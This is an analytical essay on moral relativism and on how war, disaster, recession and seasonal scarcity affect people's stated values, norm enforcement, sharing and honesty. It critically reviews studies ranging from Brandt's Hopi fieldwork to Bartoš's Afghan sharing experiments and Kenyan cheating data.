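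A related problem with Duncker's theory is that nothing could count against it if we treat every difference in judgment as proof that the act meant something different. Ragsdale tried to test the theory by asking people to rank values and then explain what they took those values to mean. People who ranked equality first tended to mean something different by it than people who ranked it last. This fits Duncker's view, but people's attitudes to equality could also shape what they take it to mean, because a person who dislikes equality is likely to describe it unattractively. Similarly, parents who have to kill a newborn may come to believe that it isn't yet fully a person because the killing would otherwise be unbearable.

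### Brandt's study of the Hopi

The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for a moral difference that no difference in belief could explain. He thought the anthropologists of his day seldom recorded enough about people's beliefs to settle the question, so he did his own fieldwork among the Hopi of the American Southwest and published it in 1954. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* describes his best-known example. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that they seldom lived long. One informant said, "Sometimes they get tired and die. Nobody objects to this."

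Brandt looked for a belief that would make this less cruel than it seemed to him. His informants did not think that animals are unable to feel pain, or that they are rewarded in the afterlife for suffering. He concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had a "basic difference of attitude" to animal suffering.

Necessity doesn't explain the custom either, since nobody needed the birds to die. This makes it a better test than Inuit infanticide, which scarcity and values could both help explain. But the evidence isn't conclusive, because the lack of objections shows only that the Hopi didn't enforce a norm against the custom. Adults may still have thought it a little unkind but not worth scolding a child for. Brandt was also comparing the Hopi with white Americans, many of whom shot birds for sport.

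The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams draws on Duncker to make a more sweeping objection. She argues that acts and words get their meaning from the culture around them, so we can never be sure that people from two cultures are disagreeing about the same thing. The encyclopedia replies that this would make agreement just as hard to establish. If she is right, Rachels can't know that the Inuit had much the same values as his readers, any more than Brandt can know that the Hopi differed from other Americans. It seems more sensible to trust careful interviews, including Brandt's, while allowing that they can be wrong.

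### Different values in similar conditions

People in similar conditions can have different customs, so customs don't depend only on current conditions. In the United States, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen found that white southerners are more likely than northerners to approve of violence in response to an insult. They trace this to the herders from remote parts of Britain who settled much of the South. A herd is easy to steal, and where there is no effective law, its owner needs a reputation for hitting back. Few southerners keep herds now and the South has plenty of police, but the attitude has survived.

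In one experiment, researchers sent employers around the country letters from an invented job applicant. In some letters, he had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and challenged him to step outside. In others, he had stolen a car when he needed money for his family. Among the 112 employers whose replies the researchers assessed, southerners were more sympathetic than northerners to the killer, but not to the thief.

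It could still be rational for a southerner to answer an insult if his neighbours would despise him for ignoring it. Their attitudes are part of his circumstances, even if the herds have gone. But an employer who writes a kind letter to a stranger in Michigan seems to believe that the killing was understandable, since the letter does nothing to protect his own reputation. So a value that began as a response to hard conditions can outlast them, and showing that a society once had a good reason for a harsh custom doesn't prove that its values never changed.

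Some object that northerners and southerners merely disapprove of such violence to different degrees. Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser, who support this objection, think a study of Maya people in the Mexican state of Chiapas is better evidence of different values. Rural Maya did not judge it worse to cause a harm by acting than to allow the same harm by doing nothing, while Maya living in a nearby town did. This bears on infanticide, because people who see no difference between killing and letting die would think no better of a mother who left her baby in the snow than of one who smothered it. But village and town life differ in many ways, so the study doesn't rule out that living conditions contributed to the difference in judgments.

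### Relativity to circumstances and relativity to culture

"What is right in one culture is wrong in others" can mean two things, as Tilley (1998) points out in *The Problem for Normative Cultural Relativism*. It can mean that right and wrong depend on circumstances, which differ from one culture to another. Or it can mean that they depend on the culture itself, even where the circumstances are the same.

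Almost every moral theory accepts that the same act can be right in some circumstances and wrong in others. Someone who always tries to produce the most happiness, for example, will condemn most killings but approve of a few. Tilley traces this idea back to Cicero and quotes Jeremy Bentham's remark that it may sometimes do good to kill a man and harm to set food before him. The exceptions that jurists wrote for famine are relative to circumstances in this way, and Rachels and Duncker were trying to show that harsh customs are too.

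Relativity to culture is the much stronger claim that an act is right whenever it fits the local norms. Tilley imagines a society that drowns every first-born child because people believe this makes plagues less frequent. One of them, who studies disease, discovers that the drownings have no effect on plagues. By the cultural claim, her discovery has no bearing on whether the drownings are right, which Tilley finds absurd. If the drownings were justified only by their circumstances, her discovery removes the justification, and people who had always hated the custom would be glad to give it up.

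How people react to such news is therefore good evidence of what they valued. If the Inuit killed babies only because they could not feed them, they should have stopped as soon as they had enough food. But in much of the Arctic, missionaries and police arrived at about the same time as trading posts, so infanticide could have ended because of new food, new beliefs or fear of punishment.

The two kinds of relativity are harder to separate when the circumstances include other people's customs. Each Inuit family lived in a society where men hunted, and each southerner lived among neighbours who despised cowards. A single family or person had to take these customs as given, although the whole society could in principle have changed them. So a preference for sons could be forced on each Inuit family and still reflect something that Inuit society valued.

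### What would count as a basic difference

A basic difference in values is one that would remain if both sides agreed on all the relevant facts. Ragsdale notes that Brandt and the philosopher William Frankena also require that the act being judged mean the same thing to both sides. Finding such a difference requires having both societies judge the same case, with the same food supply and the same choices open to the parents, not just comparing what each does at home.

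Suppose an Inuit mother of Rasmussen's time and a mother in a rich modern city were each asked to judge two women who had abandoned a baby. The first woman could carry only one baby and had found nobody to adopt her second. The other had plenty of food and help. If both mothers would forgive the first woman and condemn the second, they share a principle and live in different conditions. If they agree about everything that would happen to the babies and still judge either woman differently, they differ in values. Asking about cases between these two would show whether they also differ in how hungry a family must be before they forgive it for abandoning a baby.

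Rachels's description of Inuit infanticide gives a reason to suspect some difference in values. Unlike the starving man in Grotius's rules, Inuit parents did not have to ask anyone first or show that they were in need. Perhaps Inuit society cared less about newborns than about other people, or perhaps need was so common that nobody thought to ask for proof. The mother's answer about the well-fed woman would help decide between these explanations, although it might depend on whether the mother was hungry when she gave it.

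## Do war and disaster change what people value, and for how long?

Psychologists have asked people about their values before, during and after wars, terrorist attacks and recessions, but rarely while they were starving. Most use a questionnaire by Shalom Schwartz that covers ten values: security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (concern for people one knows), universalism (concern for everyone and for nature), self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement and power. People rate how important each value is as a guiding principle, or how much they resemble someone who thinks it important.

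*Changes in Young Europeans' Values During the Global Financial Crisis* (Sortheix, Parker and colleagues, 2019) explains that Schwartz arranges these values in a circle. Values that people can easily pursue together, such as tradition and conformity, are neighbours. Security and tradition are opposite stimulation and self-direction, because someone who wants to keep things as they are can't easily seek novelty too. Concern for others is opposite power and achievement. Researchers usually subtract a person's average rating from each of their ratings, since some people call everything important. So when the adjusted score for one value rises, others have to fall, even if the person cares about them as much as ever.

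A higher rating for security is also weaker evidence of changed values than it looks. A mother who has always wanted her children to be safe may give security little thought until rockets land nearby. She might then rate it higher without caring about their safety any more than before.

### War and terrorism

In July 2006, war broke out between Israel and the Lebanese movement Hezbollah, which fired thousands of rockets at northern Israel before a ceasefire on 14 August. Daniel, Fortuna and colleagues surveyed 39 adolescents from the bombed area, aged about 13, four times between 24 July and 27 September (*Early Adolescents' Value Development at War Time*, 2013). The adolescents came to value security, tradition and power more, and conformity, pleasure, independence and concern for others less. The researchers combined security, tradition and power into one score on a scale from -1 to 7,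 which rose from 3.41 to 4.05 for boys and from 3.22 to 3.76 for girls. Six weeks after the ceasefire, it had not begun to fall.

The war may not have caused all of this. The adolescents spent four weeks of that summer at a camp in Detroit, where they followed the war through their families. Nobody had surveyed them before the war began, and the study had no comparison group. Most of the boys' increase came after the ceasefire, which is hard to explain as a response to immediate danger, though they may have been reacting to what they found at home.

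*Value changes during war* (2025), which has a better design, reports on 600 Jewish Israelis aged 18 to 35 who were surveyed several weeks before Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023 and again eight months later, during the war in Gaza. The security of society and power over others had become more important to them, while achievement and the freedom to choose their own actions had become less important. Among people who felt more personally threatened, the value placed on dominance rose more and concern for the welfare of people in general fell more. This makes it more likely that the changes had something to do with the war, although a person whose outlook has darkened may also report more threat. The fighting was still going on at the time of the second survey, so the study can't show whether the changes outlast a war.

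For Finns, the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a much briefer and more distant shock. Verkasalo, Goodwin and Bezmenova (2006), in *Values Following a Major Terrorist Incident*, compared matched samples of 419 adolescents and 222 university students. Adolescents surveyed the day after the attacks rated security higher than those surveyed before, but ratings in later samples were close to the earlier level. Hannes, Schiffer and von Nitzsch (2024), in *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, estimate that ratings returned to that level between eleven days and five months after the attacks.

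Changes in the United States may have lasted longer. *Character strengths before and after September 11* (2003) used an online questionnaire completed by 4,817 people. Those who took it in the two months after the attacks scored higher on kindness, love, teamwork and four other traits than those who took it before, and scores were still elevated after ten months. But participation was voluntary, and the attacks may have changed who chose to take part.

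Ukrainians' attachment to their country surged after the Russian invasion of 2022, then faded while the danger continued. Bautista, Fregenal and colleagues (2025), in *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever*, asked Ukrainians to move a small circle, representing themselves, towards a larger one representing Ukraine or democracy, with complete overlap scored as 1. The average for Ukraine was 0.71 a month before the invasion, 0.89 a month into the war and 0.72 eight months later. For democracy, the averages were 0.65, 0.77 and 0.60.

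The average may have fallen because people got used to the war, but it could also have fallen without any individual changing, because the researchers surveyed different people each time. They surveyed 1,479 people in all, and the share of women rose from 26% to 45%. By the third survey, many Ukrainians had also fled abroad or joined the army. Repeated surveys of this kind also can't distinguish a small change in nearly everyone from a large change in a few people.

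Bautista and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in Spain during the pandemic. On a scale from 0 to 6, the average feeling of unity with the country rose from 2.31 in 2019 to 2.72 in 2020, then fell to 2.21 by 2022. In an experiment, they also had 423 students write about either the hardest months of the pandemic or their last trip to work or school. Those who wrote about the pandemic scored 2.59, and the others scored 2.37. This short writing exercise produced a difference about half as large as the rise in the pandemic's first year. Remembering a shared ordeal probably brought an existing attachment to mind rather than making the students love Spain more, and some of the changes in wartime surveys may have the same explanation.

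A much larger study of Israelis since the October 2023 attack has not yet reported whether their values changed. Greenwald, Katsoty and colleagues recruited 16,330 people in three samples and followed some for a year (*Psychological function in the context of protracted stress during war*, 2026). They found that people who gave more weight to security had more symptoms of anxiety and depression. Recruitment began about a week after the attack, so the study may eventually show how values changed during the war, but it can't compare them with the same people's values before the war.

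### Recession and poverty

After the financial crisis of 2008, many young Europeans could not find work. In surveys of 54,931 people aged 16 to 35 in 16 countries from 2002 to 2014, Sortheix and colleagues found that security, tradition and benevolence became more important to young people after the crisis, and pleasure, novelty and independence became less important. Power became more important in countries that spent little on welfare and less important in those that spent a lot. This suggests that welfare affects how people respond to hard times, but the importance of tradition and benevolence rose more in the countries that spent more, where the researchers had expected smaller changes.

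Reeskens and Vandecasteele (*Hard times and European youth*, 2017) used the same European survey and reached almost the opposite conclusion. They grouped young people by country, sex and their parents' education, and compared the groups from 2008 to 2014. In groups where unemployment rose more, trust in politicians and satisfaction with life fell, but values did not change significantly. Rising national youth unemployment also had only weak and inconsistent effects on values.

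The two studies may both be right, because they make different comparisons. Sortheix and colleagues compared the years before and after the crisis, so they would detect a fear that affected everybody, including people who kept their jobs. They would also detect anything else that changed in those years, although they tried to allow for longer trends. Reeskens and Vandecasteele looked for larger changes in values where unemployment rose more, and found little sign of them. That is evidence against the idea that losing work, or seeing friends lose it, quickly changes what young people value.

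In *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese*, Tobita, Diagne and colleagues (2025) surveyed 60 households in Saint-Louis in 2018 and 200 in 2022, after the pandemic and a sharp rise in food prices. Average daily spending per person fell by about a fifth between the surveys. Power and achievement became more important to respondents, while benevolence and universalism became less important. Security did not rise in importance, and tradition still ranked highest.

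However, the question about power asked whether it was important to be rich and have expensive things. Someone who can no longer pay for rice may want money more without caring more about status. Respondents also had to pick the most and least important items from each list, so benevolence could fall just because money had become more urgent. Over the same period, the rate at which households shared lunch and dinner with outsiders rose from 23% to 34%. The second survey covered a wider range of neighbourhoods, which may explain part of either change. Still, anyone who saw only the ratings would have concluded that people in Saint-Louis had become less generous.

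### The pandemic studies

Bojanowska, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in values and well-being amidst the COVID-19 pandemic in Poland*, surveyed 215 adults nine months before Poland's first lockdown, and again two and four weeks into it. After two weeks, participants valued security and care for people close to them more than before, but after four weeks these increases were no longer significant. At four weeks, they still rated independent thought, obedience to rules, humility and tolerance higher than before the lockdown.

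The Polish respondents rated ten of the questionnaire's 19 values significantly higher after two weeks and only one, hedonism, lower. The published figures suggest that the researchers did not subtract each person's average rating from their scores. If they had, this pattern would be surprising. The average across all 19 values rose by about 0.07 points on a six-point scale, while personal security rose by 0.11. So more than half of the increase in personal security came from people rating values in general as more important.

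The same problem may explain why results from Slovenia look so different. In *How personal values follow the societal lockdown due to COVID-19*, Potocan and Nedelko (2023) surveyed 85 business students before, during and after the lockdown of spring 2020. They sorted the values into four broad groups. Ratings for all four fell during lockdown, though the fall in concern for others was not significant, and recovered afterwards. Priorities are relative, so they can't all fall at once, but people who feel discouraged may rate everything lower. Compared with the students' own average rating, concern for others became more important during lockdown, openness to change became less important, and the group containing security and tradition hardly changed.

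*Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* (Vecchione, 2022) found no average change in the values of 187 people between July 2020, when the virus seemed to be in retreat, and the peak of the second wave in November. But compared with the rest, the 44 people whose finances had worsened came to value security, tradition and conformity more. Italians may already have changed their priorities in the spring, before the study began.

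Hannes and colleagues surveyed 1,328 German students who were working through a real career decision, with a new group each January from 2019 to 2022. During the second lockdown, students rated family and partner as less important and nature as more important. Both changes had largely or wholly reversed a year later, but the rating for freedom stayed higher. The researchers suggest that students stuck at their parents' homes had seen enough of their families. If so, the lower rating doesn't mean that they loved their parents less.

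Concern for others may also fade as an emergency drags on. Vecchione describes an Australian study in which security and related values became more important in April 2020 and slipped back slightly by the end of the year. Concern for others went on falling. In France, researchers asked people during the first lockdown to describe their values twice, once as they usually were and once during the outbreak. They gave security, tradition and conformity more weight the second time. Some may have guessed what the researchers expected, but these answers suggest that people can regard their emergency priorities as temporary while they are still acting on them. (What such reversals imply for a model of values is a separate question.)

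A change in how people rate their values doesn't always predict a change in how they behave, either. In Italy, people who had come to rate security and related values as more important reported more cautious behaviour, such as taking steps to avoid illness. But a rise in concern for others didn't predict more helping.

### Shipwrecks and sudden danger

Hume expected people in a shipwreck to grab whatever would save them. Elinder and Erixson (2012), in *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters*, examined 18 shipwrecks over three centuries, involving more than 15,000 people. Women survived more often than men on the *Titanic*, as would be expected if men had generally followed the rule of "women and children first", but less often across all 18 shipwrecks. Captains and crew survived more often than passengers. The researchers concluded that people mostly looked after themselves.

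That probably goes too far, because a list of survivors doesn't show what anyone did. Crew members knew the ship, while women often wore heavy clothes and could not swim, so more women could have died even if many men tried to help them. The records do show that the rule usually didn't make up for these disadvantages. Women fared better relative to men when the captain ordered the men to let them go first, which suggests that the norm depended heavily on enforcement.

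Frey, Savage and Torgler (2010) compared the *Titanic*, which took over two and a half hours to sink, with the *Lusitania*, which took 18 minutes, and argued that people need time to act on such norms. But Elinder and Erixson found no connection between how long a ship took to sink and how women fared. Their sample of 18 ships is too small to rule out a connection, but their finding makes the comparison of two wrecks much less persuasive.

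People behaved very differently after the bombs on London's transport network in July 2005. Drury, Cocking and Reicher (2009), in *The Nature of Collective Resilience*, analysed accounts from witnesses and more than 90 survivors. Selfish behaviour was rare and help was common, and some people took risks for strangers even though they feared they might die. Survivors may prefer to remember kindness, as those of Leningrad apparently did. The situation also required less of them than a shipwreck would have. A passenger in a dark tunnel could comfort an injured stranger without giving up his own way out, whereas a seat in a lifeboat or a piece of bread in a siege can save only one person.

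Such solidarity may not last. According to research on natural disasters that Bautista and colleagues summarize, people who feel they share a fate form new groups and help one another. Their sense of unity can then decline as support runs short, inequalities appear and further problems follow the disaster. This resembles the early part of the famine model, in which people share more at first and less as the shortage continues.

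### Cooperation after war

War seems to have a longer-lasting effect on cooperation. In *Can War Foster Cooperation?*, Bauer, Blattman and colleagues (2016) reviewed nearly 20 studies that used surveys and experiments from more than 40 countries. People exposed to more violence tended to take a larger part in community life than those exposed to less, and they were more generous in experimental games. These differences often lasted for years after the fighting.

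The studies mostly compare people after a war, so they can't show directly that anyone changed. Less cooperative people may have been more likely to leave or die, and fighters may have attacked people who were already active in their villages. The review finds that these explanations don't account for the whole pattern. In northern Uganda, for example, a rebel group abducted young people largely at random, and the former abductees were later more likely to vote.

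Even if violence caused the cooperation, people's values may not have changed. Someone who has lost a house and relatives needs the neighbours more, and has a good reason to attend village meetings. Generosity in an anonymous game is harder to explain this way, although players may carry habits of cooperation into it. (Experiments on hunger and seasonal scarcity, which come later, try to separate such explanations more directly.)

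There is less evidence that the effect extends beyond a person's own group. The review found some signs that exposure to violence mainly strengthens cooperation within the group, and warns that this need not make peace more likely. Even local cooperation suffered in some places. *Legacies of violence* (Cassar, Grosjean and Whitt, 2013) found that people more exposed to Tajikistan's civil war trusted others in their own communities less. Neighbours there had often been on opposite sides, so the war gave them little reason to think of the village as one group.

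The effect of war also seems to depend on how old people are when they experience it. For *War's Enduring Effects on the Development of Egalitarian Motivations and In-Group Biases* (2014), Bauer, Cassar and colleagues asked more than 1,000 children and adults in Georgia and Sierra Leone to divide rewards between themselves and others. Those who had been more affected by war between the ages of about 7 and 20 divided more equally with members of their own group, but not with outsiders. War had no measurable effect on those who were younger at the time and only a weak one on those who were older.

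The surveys of values only partly fit this pattern. The Israeli adolescents' scores were less stable over nine weeks than adults' scores usually are over six. But the Polish respondents were 55 on average, and some of their ratings changed within two weeks of a lockdown. So adults' stated priorities can also change quickly in an emergency, though they may change back more often than children's do. An adult who cooperates more during a war has earlier habits and attachments to return to when it ends, which a child who grows up during the war may lack.

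## Does scarcity change preferences or the enforcement of norms?

A man who goes to more village meetings after a war may care more about his neighbours or may just need them more. Economists try to separate these explanations by giving people the same sum of money in good times and bad and seeing what they do with it. Farmers suit such experiments because many run short of food or cash before every harvest, whatever their character.

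### Sharing and punishment in northern Afghanistan

The economist Vojtěch Bartoš, in *Seasonal Scarcity and Sharing Norms*, measured sharing and its enforcement separately in ten villages in Balkh, a poor province of northern Afghanistan. He recruited 291 farmers in April 2013, when food and money were short, and found 207 of them again in October, after the harvest. In April, the men had lost nearly eight days of the past month to illness or injury, compared with about two in October. They also reported more stress in April, and 86% were in debt, down to 70% after the harvest.

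The men played two games, anonymously, with others from their own village. One was the dictator game, which the Ik also played. Here the giver had ten units to divide, worth 100 afghanis or about two dollars. (A day's casual labour paid about 150 afghanis.)

The other game added third-party punishment, in which an uninvolved observer can pay to fine someone who divided a sum unfairly. The observer received five units and could spend one to take three from the giver, or two to take six. He had to decide in advance what he would do about every possible gift, from nothing to all ten units. He kept none of what he took and gained no reputation for fairness, so Bartoš takes these fines as a measure of how willing people are to enforce sharing for its own sake.

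Bartoš used the same sums in both seasons. If the men had been dividing their own grain, smaller gifts in April might have shown only that they had less to give. Fixed sums don't fully solve this problem, because money matters more to a man who is short of food, and common goods cost about 50% more in the lean season. Bartoš therefore raised the sums by half in some of the April sessions, and the men's choices did not differ significantly.

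| | Lean season | After harvest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average gift, no fines possible (of 10 units) | 3.03 | 3.22 |
| Average gift, fines possible | 2.87 | 3.10 |
| Observers who would fine a man for giving nothing | 62% | 94% |
| Smallest gift that observers would leave unpunished, on average | 1.35 | 3.03 |

Gifts hardly changed between the lean season and the harvest, but observers were much more lenient in the lean season. When Bartoš matched givers and observers at random 1,000 times on a computer, observers fined about 18% of givers in the lean season and 40% after the harvest.

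In the plain dictator game, almost 65% of givers stayed within one unit of their earlier gift, and over 30% gave exactly the same amount. The steady average therefore does not seem to come mainly from some men becoming more generous while others became meaner. Only 22 of the 68 givers remembered what they had given six months before, so few can have been trying to look consistent. Bartoš calculates that he could have detected a change of about 12% in the average gift, so he may have missed a smaller one.

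### Had the norm changed?

Bartoš considers two explanations for the leniency. One is that the men had state-dependent preferences, meaning they ranked the same outcomes differently in different circumstances. A man who was worse off in April might have cared less about punishing meanness. If so, the men whose fortunes had fallen most should have become the most lenient.

Bartoš found no sign of this. He compared the men using an index of assets, diet, illness and stress. The smallest gift an observer would accept fell by 1.60 units among the 42 men who were worse off in April, and by 1.10 among the ten who weren't. This difference could easily be due to chance. When he used cash income instead, the men who had earned less in April had changed less than the others, but this difference wasn't significant either.

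The village's hardship predicted the change better. Observers had become more lenient in villages where average poverty had risen more. Bartoš infers that the villages' norms had changed and that individual preferences probably had not, though he calls the evidence only suggestive.

It rests on ten villages and on the 52 observers who gave consistent answers in both seasons. A village average is also less noisy than an index of one man's hardship, so a real link between a man's own hardship and his leniency could appear only in the averages. A man's preferences could also depend on how his village is doing. Someone who sees hunger around him may become less willing to punish, even if he has plenty of food himself.

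Another explanation requires no change in norms or values. A fine takes money from the giver and doesn't pass it on to anyone poorer. A stingy giver who is fined in October loses some spending money, but in April his children may miss a meal, and the observer doesn't know who he is or how much he has at home. This reason for holding back is stronger in villages with more hardship, even for an observer who is doing well himself. So an observer with the same values all year would be most lenient in the villages that suffered most, which is what Bartoš found.

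Bartoš argues that a change in the value of money is unlikely to explain both the steady gifts and the weaker punishment. But it could if people also consider what money is worth to others. In a lean season, a gift costs the giver more and helps the recipient more, and these two effects may roughly cancel out. Imposing a fine costs the observer more and hurts the person fined more, so both effects discourage punishment.

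The men's expectations are another reason to be cautious about saying that the norm of sharing changed. Observers expected gifts averaging 3.15 units in April and 3.41 in October, and the difference is not significant. About 71% of givers expected to escape a fine in both seasons, so they don't seem to have noticed that the observers had become more lenient. The share of observers who thought that most others would fine a man for giving nothing did fall, from 79% after the harvest to 65% in the lean season, but by much less than the fines did.

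So the villagers still expected about the same amount of sharing but became less willing to punish those who didn't share. I would call that weaker enforcement of the same norm. Bartoš did not ask them how much a man ought to give, and he recommends that later studies measure this directly.

The leniency may have been part of the norm. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, whom Bartoš cites, described communities that lowered their fines during shortages for taking too much water, without losing cooperation. These lower fines resemble the jurists' exceptions for a starving thief, and they protect people who really have too little to share.

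### Checks and weaknesses

All the men who played twice played first in the lean season, so they might have punished more in October because they knew the game better. To test this, Bartoš recruited 204 new men in October. They punished about as much as the returning men, which makes practice an unlikely explanation. But the new men gave significantly more in the plain dictator game than the returning men. Among men who played only once, those who played after the harvest gave about half a unit more than those who played in April. These were different men, and Bartoš doesn't test this difference, but it makes it a little less certain that sharing stayed stable.

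He also looked for other events that could have changed behaviour between the rounds, and found no elections, little violence nearby, and one flash flood in neighbouring districts that did no damage in the villages. The results were similar among Tajiks and Hazaras, the two ethnic groups in the study.

A harder problem is that 84 men dropped out, 62 of them to look for work in Iran, in a city or in another village. Their choices in April resembled those of the men who stayed, but nobody knows how they would have played in October. Bartoš also invited only men, for cultural reasons, so he could not learn whether women, who may decide what happens to food inside the house, become more lenient too.

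The main limitation is that the scarcity was mild and the farmers expected it. They ate meat about three times a month in the lean season and four times after the harvest. They also knew the harvest was coming, which gave them a reason to treat their neighbours well in the meantime. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Bartoš (2016) left open whether sharing would survive an unexpected or prolonged shortage. In laboratory games, cooperation usually declines over repeated rounds if nobody can punish free riders. The farmers played each game only once per season, so they had no chance to learn that stinginess went unpunished.

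In both seasons of the Afghan game, people gave slightly less when an observer could fine them than when he couldn't. We therefore can't conclude from the steady giving across seasons that sharing would survive without enforcement in a village where enforcement normally makes people share more.

Some emergencies seem to make people less lenient. Bartoš (2016) mentions an experiment in which Israelis punished uncooperative behaviour more during the 2006 war with Hezbollah than before or soon after it. He suggests that an external enemy may affect a group differently from a shortage, in which the danger comes from selfish people within the group.

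### Farmers in Thailand and Guatemala

Thai rice farmers shared money much as the Afghans did, but punished differently. For *The Effect of Financial Constraints on In-Group Bias*, Boonmanunt and Meier (2020) recruited 568 farmers from 48 villages and tested half the villages before the harvest and half after. Monthly household income averaged about 11,500 baht before the harvest and 42,400 after. The farmers gave away about the same amount in both periods, 35.2 of 100 baht before the harvest and 34.6 after.

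The farmers also played a game in which two people could cooperate or keep their money, and a third could pay to fine them. Observers spent an average of 3.74 baht on fining an uncooperative person from their own village before the harvest, and 3.02 baht after it. If scarcity always made people more lenient towards their neighbours, they should have spent less before the harvest. They spent an average of 4.36 baht on fining an uncooperative person from another village before the harvest, and 5.34 baht after it. Boonmanunt and Meier conclude that farmers favoured their own village in this game only when they had more money. But the bias was not significantly larger after the harvest than before it, so the evidence for this conclusion is weak.

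The Thai farmers were enforcing cooperation, whereas the Afghans were enforcing sharing. The Thai farmers were also short of money but not of food. Only one of them named the month of the experiment as the hardest for food, so an observer had less reason than in the Afghan experiment to worry that a fine would leave someone hungry.

*Poverty Negates the Impact of Social Norms on Cheating* (Boonmanunt, Kajackaite and Meier, 2020) describes a test of honesty with the same farmers. Each farmer privately drew a number from one to ten and received ten baht times the number they reported. Honest reports would average 5.5. The average reported number was 6.61 before the harvest and 6.64 after it, so the farmers cheated a little, and poverty made no difference.

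Other farmers first heard that most farmers in the province found cheating for one's own benefit unacceptable. This reduced the average report by 0.68 after the harvest but by only 0.30 before it, and the second reduction was not statistically significant. Boonmanunt and colleagues suggest that poor farmers were too preoccupied with money to absorb the reminder, or could not afford to act on it. If they are right, poverty can stop a norm from influencing people who still hold it. But each group had only about 140 farmers, and the gap between 0.68 and 0.30 could easily be due to chance.

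*The effects of scarcity on cheating and in-group favoritism* (Aksoy and Palma, 2019) also found that coffee farmers in an isolated Guatemalan village cheated no more for their own benefit when they were short of money than during the harvest. In AgriLife Today's *Cheater, cheater* (2019), Aksoy takes the similar result from Thailand as a sign that this isn't peculiar to Guatemala. The farmers favoured members of their own group during the harvest, both when sharing and when cheating on someone else's behalf, but not when money was short. This is the opposite of the famine model, in which people narrow their sharing to those closest to them, though a seasonal loss of income may be much too mild to test that model.

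### Permanent scarcity in Namibia

In southern Namibia, some herders have lived with poor pasture for decades. Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2013), in *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation*, compared 60 people from an area with good grazing to 60 from an area where the land produced less than a quarter as much fodder. All 120 belonged to the Nama ethnic group. The difference in grazing came mainly from the soil, not from how the herders behaved.

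Two players each received ten Namibian dollars, and each could pay one dollar to destroy five of the other's. Nobody could gain money this way, yet 40% of people in the poor area did it, compared with 23.3% in the better one.

Some may have acted out of fear, since 81% of those who expected their partner to destroy their money destroyed the partner's. But even among those who did not expect this, 22% in the poor area and 7% in the better one paid to destroy their partner's money. So lower trust doesn't seem to fully explain why people in the poor area were more destructive.

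People in the poor area were no less cooperative, though. In another game, players could put money into a common fund that benefited everyone in their group. Players from the poor area contributed an average of 4.73 of their ten dollars, compared with 4.45 in the better area. Prediger and colleagues suggest that people cooperate when everyone can gain, and turn spiteful when they can't gain anything and are afraid of falling behind.

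In experiments in Namibia and Afghanistan, people could pay to reduce someone else's money. Namibians did so more often where pasture was permanently poor, while Afghans did so less often in the lean season. A general reluctance to spend money in hard times therefore can't explain both results. The Namibian difference may reflect attitudes learned over generations, but it could also have a local cause unrelated to scarcity, since there was only one group in each area and only 24 people chose destruction in the poorer area, compared with 14 in the other.

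### An unexpected slump in Kenya

In *Hitting Rock Bottom*, Alfonsi, Bauer and colleagues (2026) partly answer Bartoš's question about unexpected hardship. They measured cheating among 5,664 adults in Kenya, where the pandemic cut earnings. By coincidence, they interviewed a randomly chosen half before the crisis and the other half during it, when median earnings were 51% lower.

Each person silently chose heads or tails, saw five coins on a screen, and then reported the choice. The more coins matched the reported side, the more the person earned. The researchers couldn't tell whether any one person had lied, but if everyone were honest, about half would report the side that paid better. They estimated the share of cheats by doubling the excess over 50%. If 71.5% report the better side, for example, about 43% are cheating.

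That was the rate before the crisis. Cheating rose to 72% during the crisis, and was over 90% by the end of the interviews, more than a year into it. The increase was 38 percentage points in cities, where people had lost more income, and 19 points in the countryside. Asking people about their savings and debts just before the game increased cheating, but only during the crisis. Before the crisis, farmers cheated about equally in all seasons, as in Thailand and Guatemala. This suggests that a large, unexpected and lasting loss of income affects people differently from an ordinary lean season.

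Alfonsi and colleagues ask whether hardship "undermines preferences for honesty", but the model they use to explain the increase doesn't require any change in how much people value honesty. In the model, a person cheats if

U(Y + B) − U(Y) ≥ C(τ, L).

Y is the person's income and B is what they can gain by lying, so the left side is how much better off the extra money would make them. C is how much worse they would feel for lying. It rises with their intrinsic preference for honesty, τ, and falls with how many others they think are lying, L. When people's income falls, the same gain is worth more to them, so more people lie. As people notice this, L rises, lying feels less shameful, and still more people lie. All of this can happen without any change in τ.

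This would explain why cheating kept rising, and it resembles what Yarov wrote about Leningrad, where immoral acts seemed less terrible once others were committing them. But the researchers didn't measure what people believed about others' honesty, and each person played only once, so we can't tell whether a drop in τ also contributed. The pandemic also changed more than incomes, although the researchers found that health, religion and political attitudes didn't explain the increase. They didn't measure sharing or punishment, so their results don't show whether Bartoš's villagers would have kept sharing through such a crisis.

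### From a missed meal to starvation

Unlike these experiments, *Acute hunger does not always undermine prosociality* (Häusser, Stahlecker and colleagues, 2019) isolated hunger itself, in four studies with 795 people in Germany. In two of them, students ate nothing after ten in the evening, and the next day only half got food before playing. In another, the researchers approached people outside a cafeteria before or after lunch.

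Hunger made almost no difference. People dividing six euros gave away €2.60 before lunch and €2.67 after it. Those dividing packs of nuts gave away about half either way, although hungry people could have eaten the nuts. Across all the tasks in which one person alone decided what another would get, hungry people were less generous by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a very small effect.

Other people expected hunger to reduce giving much more than it did. The researchers told 197 people how much the group that had eaten gave and asked them to guess how much the hungry group gave. The average guess was €1.96. If people in a real shortage also overestimate how selfish hunger makes others, they may stop sharing because they expect nothing in return.

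Häusser and colleagues say that life-threatening hunger is beyond the scope of their research, but they suggest that even severe hunger might not undermine generosity by itself. Their results give little support for that, because a student who has missed breakfast knows that lunch is coming, and his body has barely begun to use its reserves.

The Minnesota Starvation Experiment of 1944–45 came much closer to famine. Its subjects had volunteered to help doctors learn how to treat starving people after the war, and the physiologist Ancel Keys fed them about half of what they normally ate. As the men lost weight, they became withdrawn, irritable, depressed and obsessed with food, and lost their sense of humour and interest in sex. Many were still in low spirits when they first got more food, and some became even more irritable in the first weeks of refeeding. So a famine could keep affecting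 how people feel about one another for some time after the food returns.

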